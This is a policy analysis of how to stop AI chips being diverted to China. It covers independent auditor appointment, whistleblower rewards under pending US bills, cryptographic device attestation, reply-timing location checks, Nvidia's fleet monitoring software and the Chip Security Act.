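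Making audits certain reduced the missing money by less than a third. One reason may be that the auditors mostly found procedural errors, such as faulty paperwork, and seldom found proof of a crime. Officials in the audited villages also adapted by giving more of the construction jobs to their relatives, which an audit was less likely to expose as theft.

Chip companies could make a similar switch. If auditors become good at counting servers, a company that wants to supply a forbidden customer has a reason to keep the servers in place and rent the customer access to them instead. An auditor who only counts servers would record this as an improvement.

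### From smokestacks to servers

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in chip audits. A buyer that hires its own auditor wants a clean report, and a supplier that hopes to sell the buyer more may want one too. Appointing auditors at random and paying them from a central fund would prevent either company from choosing or paying its auditor, and both reforms can be applied regardless of what the auditor is measuring.

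Regulators could also look for suspicious patterns, as Duflo and colleagues did when they noticed how many readings fell just under the limit. If about 1% of genuine servers fail to start on any given day, an auditor who tests 30 servers at each of 20 sites should find about six failures among the 600. The chance of finding none is only about 0.2%, so an auditor who reports no failures may have tested nothing or left out awkward results.

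A recheck is less likely to catch a staged site. In Gujarat, a recheck could expose a false reading because the factory was still polluting ten days later. If a company fills a warehouse with dummy servers and leaves them there, a second team that counts boxes will get the same total as the first. Under Gujarat's bonus formula, both teams would earn the top rate for accuracy. The dummies allegedly shown to both Super Micro and Commerce could have fooled two honest teams.

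The second team therefore needs to use a better test than the first. Accuracy bonuses would then also help against staging, because an auditor who expects the second team to open the boxes has a reason to open them during the first audit.

In Gujarat, the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. That difference would matter little to an auditor offered $1 million by a smuggler. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. If only three or four firms in Malaysia can test AI servers, a company could get to know all of them, and random appointment would offer less protection.

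The dirtiest plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. BIS has no comparable authority over a foreign data centre, though more truthful audits would help it decide whom to refuse a licence.

### Who discovers fraud

Even a company that chooses its own auditor can't easily stop its employees from noticing wrongdoing. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, asks its members how the frauds they worked on were discovered. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and external audits 2%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

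These figures cover occupational fraud, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. In such fraud the employer is the victim and normally wants to know, but in a chip diversion the employer may be making money from the crime. An employee who reports a diversion to the boss could be warning one of the culprits. In the ACFE's cases, people who reported outside the formal channels most often told their direct supervisor.

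Fraud by large companies is a closer comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 19%, industry regulators 16%, auditors and the media 14% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, only 6%. In a later version, employees exposed 17% of 216 cases, according to Whistleblower Network News' *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010).

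Employees matter in both datasets, but auditors do much better in the second, probably because financial auditors look for misstatements big enough to mislead investors. The median loss in the ACFE's cases was $104,000, and an external auditor could reasonably miss a theft of that size at a large company.

The ACFE's data, like the court records, leave out undiscovered frauds, and each method's share depends partly on how often it had a chance to work. The figures therefore don't show that a tip is about 20 times as effective as an external audit.

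More audits might be the better investment even if tips account for most discovered frauds. Suppose external auditors examine 100 frauds and expose 20, while colleagues notice signs of 900 others and report 90. Tips would then account for 82% of the discoveries, although auditors exposed a fifth of the frauds they examined and colleagues reported only a tenth of those they noticed.

The ACFE acknowledges that its data do not cover every fraud, and its members chose which cases to submit.

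The data show that insiders often know about a fraud and that some of them will report it. A large diversion needs many people, which makes it vulnerable to such reports. Sun allegedly wrote that staging the warehouses for the August 2025 audit would take about 100 workers. If each had understood what was happening and had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been about 63%. But warehouse workers who are told to move boxes may not know that they are hiding a crime, or that a US agency would want to hear about it.

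### Rewards for reporting diversion

The US government already rewards informants in other fields. The SEC can pay 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large securities cases, and the Treasury runs a similar programme for money laundering and sanctions violations. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of what the government recovers. These programmes might cover a chip diversion that also involved lying to investors or laundering the proceeds, but none is designed for export controls.

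Dyck and colleagues found that rewards for exposing fraud against the government led to more discoveries without more frivolous lawsuits. This is encouraging, but a tip takes less time and money than a lawsuit, so bad tips could be a bigger problem than bad lawsuits.

Congress has considered a whistleblower programme specifically for export violations. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the Commerce Department would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collected because of their information. The department would have to open a secure reporting website within 120 days and decide within 60 days whether each report was credible. People could report anonymously, but might have to identify themselves to get paid.

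The bill is not yet law. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. A House committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April (Congress Docket, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). In June, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described the Senate's bill as pending in the House. That page belongs to a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would gain business from the programme.

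The whistleblower bill could also become law as part of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December with three measures on chips. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) names the three, and the whistleblower bill isn't among them. It could still be elsewhere in the text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. If it isn't, the House must pass it separately before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or its supporters will have to start again.

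**Size of the reward.** The reward depends on the fine Commerce collects, not on the value of the chips or the importance of the tip. A $10 million fine would earn the informant between $1 million and $3 million. Super Micro's penalties over Iran came to about $455,000. Even if all of that had counted, the reward would have been at most about $137,000, which may not be enough to risk a career for. If Commerce fined a front company that had no money left, the informant would get nothing. The bill's award rules also don't mention the value of forfeited goods, although forfeiture is one of the outcomes the programme is meant to encourage.

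The award rules do not expressly exclude people who took part in the diversion. These people often have the best evidence, though paying them may seem unfair. Rewards also make a conspiracy harder to hold together, because each member has to worry that another will report first. In the bribery model, the company would have to buy the silence of everyone who knows, including the broker and the warehouse manager.

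**Auditors and compliance staff.** The bill restricts rewards for people who learned of the violation through certain compliance or auditing jobs, presumably to stop them from keeping quiet at work and selling what they find to the government. There are three exceptions. One applies 120 days after the person told a supervisor or a senior compliance official, a far longer period than the three weeks of Company-1's alleged rush of shipments. Another covers conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", which fits fraud against investors better than a profitable diversion. The third applies when the company obstructs an investigation, and would be more useful against a complicit employer.

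The bill also has protections against false reports. Informants must submit their information under penalty of perjury to receive a reward, and Commerce can bar people who repeatedly send reports that aren't credible. A malicious competitor could still send an anonymous tip without risking anything. BIS's investigators reportedly already have more leads than they can handle, so a 60-day deadline for each new report could make them rush unless Congress also pays for more staff.

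### Informants outside the United States

Many people who know about chip diversions work in Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore or China. The bill lets non-US citizens collect rewards, but it probably protects them much less against retaliation.

Under the bill, an employee who loses a job for reporting could sue in a US district court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. This might work against an American server maker, but it would be far less useful to a technician at a Malaysian data centre whose employer has no US office or assets. Even if a US court agreed to hear the case, it would struggle to enforce its ruling. The parties could summon witnesses from anywhere in the United States, but the colleagues who could support the technician's story would probably be in Malaysia.

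Informants' confidentiality is also limited. Commerce generally may not reveal an informant's identity, but it can share that information with foreign law enforcement under whatever promises of confidentiality it considers appropriate, which could put informants in some countries at risk. It may also have to identify the informant to a defendant in a public proceeding. A Chinese employee might be arrested as well as dismissed. A large reward could cover a penalty like the one in ZTE's secrecy agreements, but it would do little to help an employee who was arrested.

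Governments can reduce these dangers by accepting reports through lawyers, as the bill allows, and by using tips to decide where to look rather than as evidence. If a technician reports that a warehouse is full of dummies, BIS can visit it unannounced and rely on what its officers find. The anonymous tip in Singapore appears to have served a similar purpose, since it started the police investigation.

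Whoever runs the reporting channel must also be independent of the people it might expose. Olken tested this in some of his Indonesian villages by giving residents anonymous comment forms about the road project. On average the forms had little effect, and they reduced missing spending only where schools handed them out, because village leaders then couldn't steer them to their supporters. A hotline would have the same weakness if a complicit sales director could read the reports.

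### Choosing, paying and removing the auditor

The table draws mainly on the Gujarat trial to compare safer arrangements with those that a complicit company could exploit. BIS could require the safer ones as conditions of new export licences.

| Decision | Arrangement that is easy to exploit | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The buyer, or sales staff at the supplier | BIS, by a random draw from qualified firms |
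| Who pays | The audited party, at a price it negotiates | A central fund, at a flat rate that covers a full test |
| Who rechecks | Nobody, or a colleague of the auditor | A separate body, unannounced, with a stronger test |
| Who can dismiss | The audited party | BIS, for poor accuracy or misconduct |
| Who gets the report | The audited party, which decides what to pass on | BIS and the audited party at the same time |

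An independent auditor also has to be competent. ZTE's first monitor, chosen by a judge, had no experience with export controls. BIS should therefore test firms before it admits them to the draw, and check that they do no other work for the buyer or its suppliers. It should name the auditor only shortly before the visit, so the company has little time to offer a bribe.

A central fund would cost little compared with the price of the chips. A 0.1% levy on Company-1's $2.5 billion of purchases would have raised $2.5 million, enough for 50 thorough site tests if each cost $50,000. Levies on small buyers would raise less, but BIS could pool the money and spend more of it on risky sites. The levy should be high enough to pay for real tests, since Gujarat's plants paid too little for theirs.

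Changing auditors every few years, as people often recommend, does little good if the company picks each new one. Gujarat's old rules set a three-year limit on auditors, who still falsely passed 29% of readings. Each new auditor still wanted business from the plant, or from another plant that valued leniency.

The best length of an auditor's appointment depends on the task. Counting and testing servers takes little knowledge of the company, so BIS could send a different firm each time. Finding out who owns a cloud company and who rents its machines takes much longer, and a new auditor would spend weeks learning the accounts. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in complex cases like this. BIS could appoint one firm for a long term to examine the accounts and other firms for short terms to check the machines.

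The engineering colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat were not allowed to audit the plants in the trial, so they had no future business there to protect. BIS would need similarly independent recheckers, perhaps its own officers or a university laboratory. The 20% recheck rate is a reasonable starting point for small buyers, but based on the bribery model, it seems too low where a diversion could earn tens of millions of dollars. BIS could recheck every audit of the largest sites and still make far fewer visits than if it audited every buyer itself.

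If the Chip Security Act passes, BIS may soon have to settle some of these questions. The version a House committee approved in March 2026 lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the security measures Commerce could require (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or short-notice. Commerce could fix this in its own rules by adding unannounced rechecks.

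An auditor whom nobody can dismiss is safe from a company's threats but also has less reason to work hard. BIS should be able to remove an auditor when a recheck contradicts their findings, but it should hear their explanation first, because even a careful auditor can be unlucky or deceived. An auditor should automatically lose their career for claiming to have switched on a server that has no working parts, but not for missing one convincing replica.

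The auditor's report should include serial numbers, photographs, test results and a list of anything the company refused to show, along with the verdict. BIS also has to read the reports and act on them. Gujarat's auditors had always sent their reports directly to the regulator, but under the old system the regulator didn't believe the numbers, so its review was mostly a formality.

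## Technical tests: proving a chip's identity and location

A good replica can fool even an honest auditor who sees only the outside of a server. But a replica lacks the secret key that Nvidia builds into its modern AI chips, so an auditor can use the key to verify a chip's identity. The auditor can also time the chip's reply to this test to work out the greatest distance the reply could have travelled. Both tests are hard to fake when a chip replies, but they are much weaker when it doesn't, and a diverted chip may never reply.

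### How a chip proves its identity

Device attestation uses a pair of linked keys. The private key produces a digital signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but can't forge one. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) and *EnclaveX* (2026) describe how this works on Nvidia's data-centre chips. With a register of sales added, an export check would go as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a unique private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
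2. Each time the chip starts, it mixes its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) to make a second pair of keys. It signs the new public key with the built-in private key.
3. The checker sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts this number in a report on its firmware and signs the report with the second private key.
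5. The checker verifies the signature and the random number, then follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia.
6. The checker looks up the chip's identity in the maker's register to see who bought it.

The random number prevents a buyer from recording the chip's reply, selling the chip, and playing the recording back later. The certificates show that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product, but only the register can link it to a particular sale.

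A serial-number sticker can be moved to another server, which Sun allegedly did with only a hair dryer, but the signing key is part of the chip. A dummy server can't sign anything, and a genuine server of the wrong origin will sign with the wrong identity. Attestation therefore has an s close to 1 in the sampling formula against both kinds of fake, if three assumptions hold.

The key has to be secret. If somebody copied it at the factory or extracted it from the chip, another device could impersonate the chip. The firmware also has to be sound, because a flaw could let the owner produce false reports. Nvidia can fix a flaw with an update, but an owner might reinstall the older version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that H100s appear to have some protection against this, but that it is probably not secure enough. Finally, the register has to be complete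 and correct. If an insider at a server maker enters the wrong buyer, even a valid signature will lead auditors to the wrong conclusion.

Even a valid reply doesn't reveal where the chip is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. An auditor who reads a reply on a screen in a warehouse learns only that the chip is running somewhere. To tie the reply to the server in front of them, the auditor has to control the connection to that server.

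Nvidia built attestation mainly so that customers could trust rented machines with their data. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the signed report also covers the software loaded at launch, which is some evidence of what a machine is doing. But the protected mode also encrypts a tenant's data so that the data centre's operator can't read it, so even an honest operator couldn't show an auditor the tenant's work. The report doesn't identify the tenant either.

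### Timing the reply

Location verification adds a stopwatch. A reference server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so a reply that arrives 5 ms after the request was sent must have come from within 750 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the reply probably came from within 500 km.

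Suppose the reference server is in central Singapore and a buyer declares that its chips are also in Singapore. The table gives straight-line distances and the shortest possible reply times.

| Chip's real location | Distance | Fastest reply at the speed of light | Fastest reply over straight fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.2 ms | 0.3 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 2.1 ms | 3.1 ms |
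| Sanya, on China's Hainan island | 1,980 km | 13.2 ms | 19.8 ms |
| Shenzhen, southern China | 2,600 km | 17.3 ms | 26 ms |

A chip that replies in 5 ms can't be in Shenzhen or Sanya. It could still be in Kuala Lumpur, which matters if the buyer's licence covers only Singapore. A second server in Kuala Lumpur can help, because a chip that replies to it within 1 ms is within 150 km of that city and can't be in Singapore.

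A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. A 30 ms reply could have come from anywhere within 4,500 km, an area that includes both Singapore and Shenzhen. The chip may be in China, or the network may be congested, so an auditor who treats every slow reply as proof of diversion will accuse honest companies.

An operator can add delay, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. The operator can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem to be in Singapore, because the chip can't sign the random number before receiving it. This guarantee depends on the key existing only in the chip and on the reference server reporting the time accurately.

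The guarantee also applies only to the speed-of-light limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a more precise method, which uses past measurements from each server to estimate a chip's most likely location. This method assumes the connection is about as fast as usual. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined operator could manipulate delays in either direction, which might make a chip seem nearer than it is. Auditors can reasonably use the likely location to choose whom to visit, but they should rely on the speed-of-light limit when claiming that a chip can't be in China.

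Even without tampering, the location estimate is coarse. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Central Singapore is within that distance of Johor Bahru, so the test may not show whether a chip is in Singapore or Malaysia. The test is also harder to use near China. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a reference server there would need a reply from the chip in under 1 ms to rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of reference servers in places like this.

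### Evidence from trials

There is reasonable evidence that location verification works when everyone cooperates. Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a "rudimentary version" for the H100. Nvidia demonstrated its version privately before offering it to customers, and told Wccftech that it shows which country a chip is operating in. Nvidia's monitoring system now covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and uses reply times along with other data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

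*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that this kind of tracking would take two to four years. Nvidia had it running within about 18 months, so the basic technology is no longer the main obstacle.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* describes another way to identify an individual chip, using small timing differences in its memory and evidence of its place on the network. This needs no secret key from the manufacturer, so it would reduce reliance on Nvidia. But it is aimed at people who rent consumer graphics cards and would need adapting for large data centres.

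The accounts of the H100 prototype and Nvidia's system don't include an error rate or describe a trial in which an operator tried to cheat on the test. Covering 100,000 chips is evidence that the software can handle a large fleet, but weak evidence that it can detect cheating, because most of those chips probably belong to companies with nothing to hide.

A government could fill this gap fairly cheaply by giving chips to an independent team, letting the team put them anywhere, and paying a prize each time the system accepted a false location. If none of 100 separate attempts succeeded, the government could be 95% confident that the success rate was below about 3%. The team would need to try different approaches, since 100 repetitions of one failed idea would count as little more than one attempt. The trial should also include honest operators with ordinary network faults, to measure false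 alarms.

### Nvidia's monitoring software

*Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management* introduced Nvidia's fleet software in December 2025 as an optional way for data-centre operators to keep their chips running, with a dashboard for performance, temperature and power use. Nvidia didn't present the software mainly as a defence against smuggling.

The customer installs the software, which sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* describes the software as read-only, meaning it can report on a chip but not change how the chip works. Nvidia made it generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*).

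TechSpot doubted that an opt-in tool would be much use as a check. A smuggler would have no reason to install it, and since many honest companies wouldn't bother either, its absence would be little evidence of smuggling.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" companies based outside the United States to use the software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The software is free, so cost is a poor reason to refuse it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies must join the monitoring programme to become official partners.

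Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, and many buyers aren't neoclouds. Flying Tiger, the buyer in the Taiwanese case, was a server trader, and a front company could claim to be buying for its own research. The requirement would cover more of these cases if Nvidia made every buyer's servers check in, whatever business the buyer claimed to be in.

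The readings themselves may also be unreliable. Software on a buyer's computers is only as reliable as those computers, unless the chip signs what the software sends. An auditor should therefore rely more on a reply signed by the chip than on a dashboard that lists 500 healthy chips.

Nvidia's planned compliance officer will report to both Jensen Huang and the board, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). This reporting line doesn't give anyone outside Nvidia access to the results, though the software can track processors for US government audits, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

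### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some of these voluntary checks mandatory. The original version, from May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025)). By July, a revised draft let the Commerce Department choose among several methods (U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025)). A House committee approved a later version 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025)).

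Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed text in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether an exported chip has illegally gone to a "destination of concern". The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic on-site audits or stock counts
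- periodic "attestations" from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable
- reply timing through a trusted reference server.

In the second option, "attestation" means a company's statement that all the chips are accounted for, not a cryptographic reply. This resembles self-certification, but it is open only to US-headquartered companies that keep continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of the chips. An American cloud company might qualify, but a server maker that sells its machines would not.

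Commerce could satisfy the text with periodic audits alone, without timing any replies. It could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, for example demanding a signed, timed reply from a new company in Malaysia but accepting less from an established American cloud company. The text lets Commerce record the location and current end user of each chip, and compel anyone involved in its design, sale or export to supply the information. This record may be more useful for catching a complicit company than any of the three mechanisms, because it would give inspectors a list from outside the company.

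The bill is not yet law. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, according to Faisal. The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, would require businesses to track their chips, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote that week. Negotiators may have changed details of the June wording. If they kept its deadlines and the bill becomes law this month, Commerce will have until about July 2027 to recommend methods and until December 2027 to issue the final rule.

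Opponents have argued that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, Nvidia's representatives told him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's requirement of 30 November is stronger evidence than this conversation, and it makes "infeasible" hard to defend. But the technology is still untested against an operator who wants to defeat it.

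### When the buyer, the seller or the chip won't cooperate

The table assumes that an outsider chooses which chips to test.

| Test | Complicit buyer | Complicit server maker as well | Chip that never replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | Exposes dummies and substituted machines | Still works if the chip designer supplies the register | No evidence of identity |
| Reply timing | Can rule out China for chips that reply quickly | Still works if the server maker doesn't run the reference servers | No evidence of location |
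| Nvidia's fleet software | Depends on the buyer installing it and leaving it on | Nvidia may not know that the buyer exists | A gap that Nvidia can notice only if the chip is on its list |
| Electricity supplier's records | Can expose a site with too little power for the declared chips | The same | May reveal that the declared site is nearly idle |

**Reference servers.** Avellar and Grunewald suggest that chip makers set up the reference servers. This makes sense when the suspect is a server maker or its insiders, because Super Micro's staff could not alter a measurement on Nvidia's equipment. But Nvidia would then own the keys, the register, the servers and the results. Because Nvidia has a commercial interest in results that show no violations, BIS or an independent body should run some of the servers. Mixed ownership would also make it easier to detect a server that somebody had taken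 control of, since its measurements might conflict with those from nearby servers.

Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the exporter or end user starts the test when BIS asks. That is acceptable if BIS chooses which chips to test and receives the signed replies directly. If the company chooses the chips and sends BIS a summary, the result is only as reliable as the company's other compliance certificates.

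A complicit seller can enter a false buyer in a sales register, so it would be safer to base the list of chips to check on the number manufactured. Each chip would stay on the list until it replied from a permitted place or someone accounted for it another way. Such a list would have covered the servers allegedly meant to reach Megaspeed through a Japanese front company, whatever name was on the order.

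Most diverted chips would probably not respond to location checks at all, rather than reply from Shenzhen. Chips also stop responding when they break, when an operator moves them or when a network fails. One day's data may therefore be hard to interpret, but data from a longer period helps to distinguish these cases.

In a hypothetical example, a buyer should have 10,000 chips but has diverted 200. On any given day, 3% of its remaining chips are offline for ordinary reasons, so 494 are silent in total, not many more than the 300 an honest buyer of the same size would have. If 98% of the chips offline for ordinary reasons come back online within 60 days, the diverting buyer then has 206 chips that have been silent since the first day, and the honest buyer has six.

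A deadline for the first reply would be especially useful, because the timing test can't track a chip during shipping or storage. Company-1 allegedly sent servers on to China in their boxes, so they would never have replied from the declared site. With a 30-day limit, a missed deadline would probably have raised the alarm too late to stop the servers that left in the rush of spring 2025, but it would have done so before the new orders of August 2025.

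A chip's failure to respond has to trigger some follow-up. The June text would let Commerce require a report if, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. BIS could then visit, or ask the owner to send in a random sample of the chips that didn't respond. Meanwhile, the seller could stop further deliveries.

If auditors accept a plausible excuse without checking it, a complicit buyer can say that the chips are in storage. A buyer that says it has tens of thousands of chips in storage should have to let an auditor switch some of them on.

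### Tamper-evident hardware, power and network records

Attestation and timing both depend on the key staying inside the chip, so physical protection can strengthen them. A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a trace when someone opens it. Inspectors bring their own seals, but the manufacturer would build this enclosure into the product, so insiders at a complicit manufacturer might be able to replace it. Someone also has to inspect the enclosure, unless it contains a sensor that reports when it is opened.

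*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more ambitious design called FlexHEG, which puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could check location and enforce rules about what the chip does, so it could provide evidence of how the chip is used, which a timed reply can't. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location verification to an existing FlexHEG would take less than a year, but building a secure FlexHEG is the difficult part.

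Checking power and network records requires no new hardware. If the 2,107 servers counted at Company-1 had all been genuine eight-chip machines running at full load, they would have needed roughly 22 to 34 megawatts, based on the per-chip range in the Megaspeed estimate. The electricity supplier could easily distinguish that load from the consumption of three warehouses. But consumption data would not show what the machines were or who the customer was.

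Network records can provide some evidence of how chips are used. They may show heavy traffic between a data centre and China, but encryption usually hides the content, and routing through an intermediary may conceal the destination. Some of that traffic is lawful, and an auditor would still need customer accounts and payment records to learn who was renting the chips.

### Privacy, security, cost and old chips

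Data-centre operators have a reasonable privacy objection to sending Nvidia constant readings of power use and performance. The readings could reveal when a customer is training a large model, and Nvidia sells to that customer's competitors. But a location check needs only a signed reply and a time. Nvidia could separate this check from the rest of the software, so that an operator could prove where its chips are without sharing how heavily they are used. The June text also calls for Commerce to propose rules that can work in countries whose laws protect data privacy or require data to stay in the country.

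New software can contain security flaws, and a flaw in a tool that runs on hundreds of thousands of expensive chips would attract attackers. Read-only access limits the damage an attacker could do but doesn't remove the risk. A small program that only signs and times replies would be easier to examine than a full monitoring service. The June text directs Commerce to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when it designs later, stronger mechanisms.

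The cost is small for this industry, though estimates differ. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for developing the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the reference servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which draws on the same earlier study by Brass and Aarne, gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years, with several dozen servers. The higher estimate is safer for planning. At $12.5 million, one year of running the servers would equal 0.5% of what Company-1 spent on servers over two years.

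Following up the test results could cost more than collecting them. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Chip Security Act to add work for ten BIS employees and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031 (CBO (2026)). The tasks it lists include writing rules, processing licences and finding unlicensed exporters, but not visiting warehouses where chips have stopped responding to checks. If BIS lacks the officers to investigate these cases, the tests will do little to deter complicit buyers.

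Chips already sold are harder to cover than new ones. The June text applies only to chips exported or transferred after the rule takes effect, so it wouldn't reach a server that stays in the same company's hands abroad. A firmware update could add the timing test to some older chips, but the owner has to install it. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's version would start with the Blackwell generation, which would leave out the H100s and H200s in the Super Micro case unless Nvidia extended it. Nvidia could make repairs and software support conditional on joining. That might persuade an ordinary data centre, but it wouldn't bring back chips already in China.

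### The backdoor dispute

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a device) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet US export limits for China. The regulator pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features but published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied the accusation and has said its fleet software contains no kill switch, backdoor or hardware tracking. The dispute widened in July 2026, when Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

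A location check doesn't require a backdoor. The chip has to sign a random number, and the reference server has to measure how long the reply takes. Neither step lets Nvidia or the US government read a customer's data or switch the chip off.

The suspicion isn't absurd, however. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses chips that would restrict their own operation in places under export controls. The June text of the Chip Security Act states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a feature that limits a chip to certain places, but this clause doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring them under some other power. Congress could give foreign buyers a clearer assurance by prohibiting such features.

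Some buyers may choose chips from other countries anyway. The June text allows Commerce to waive the requirements, with at least 30 days' notice to Congress, if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and other export powers haven't solved the problem. Nvidia could also reduce the problem by publishing the location check's code and letting independent laboratories, including some its foreign customers trust, test whether the program does anything else.
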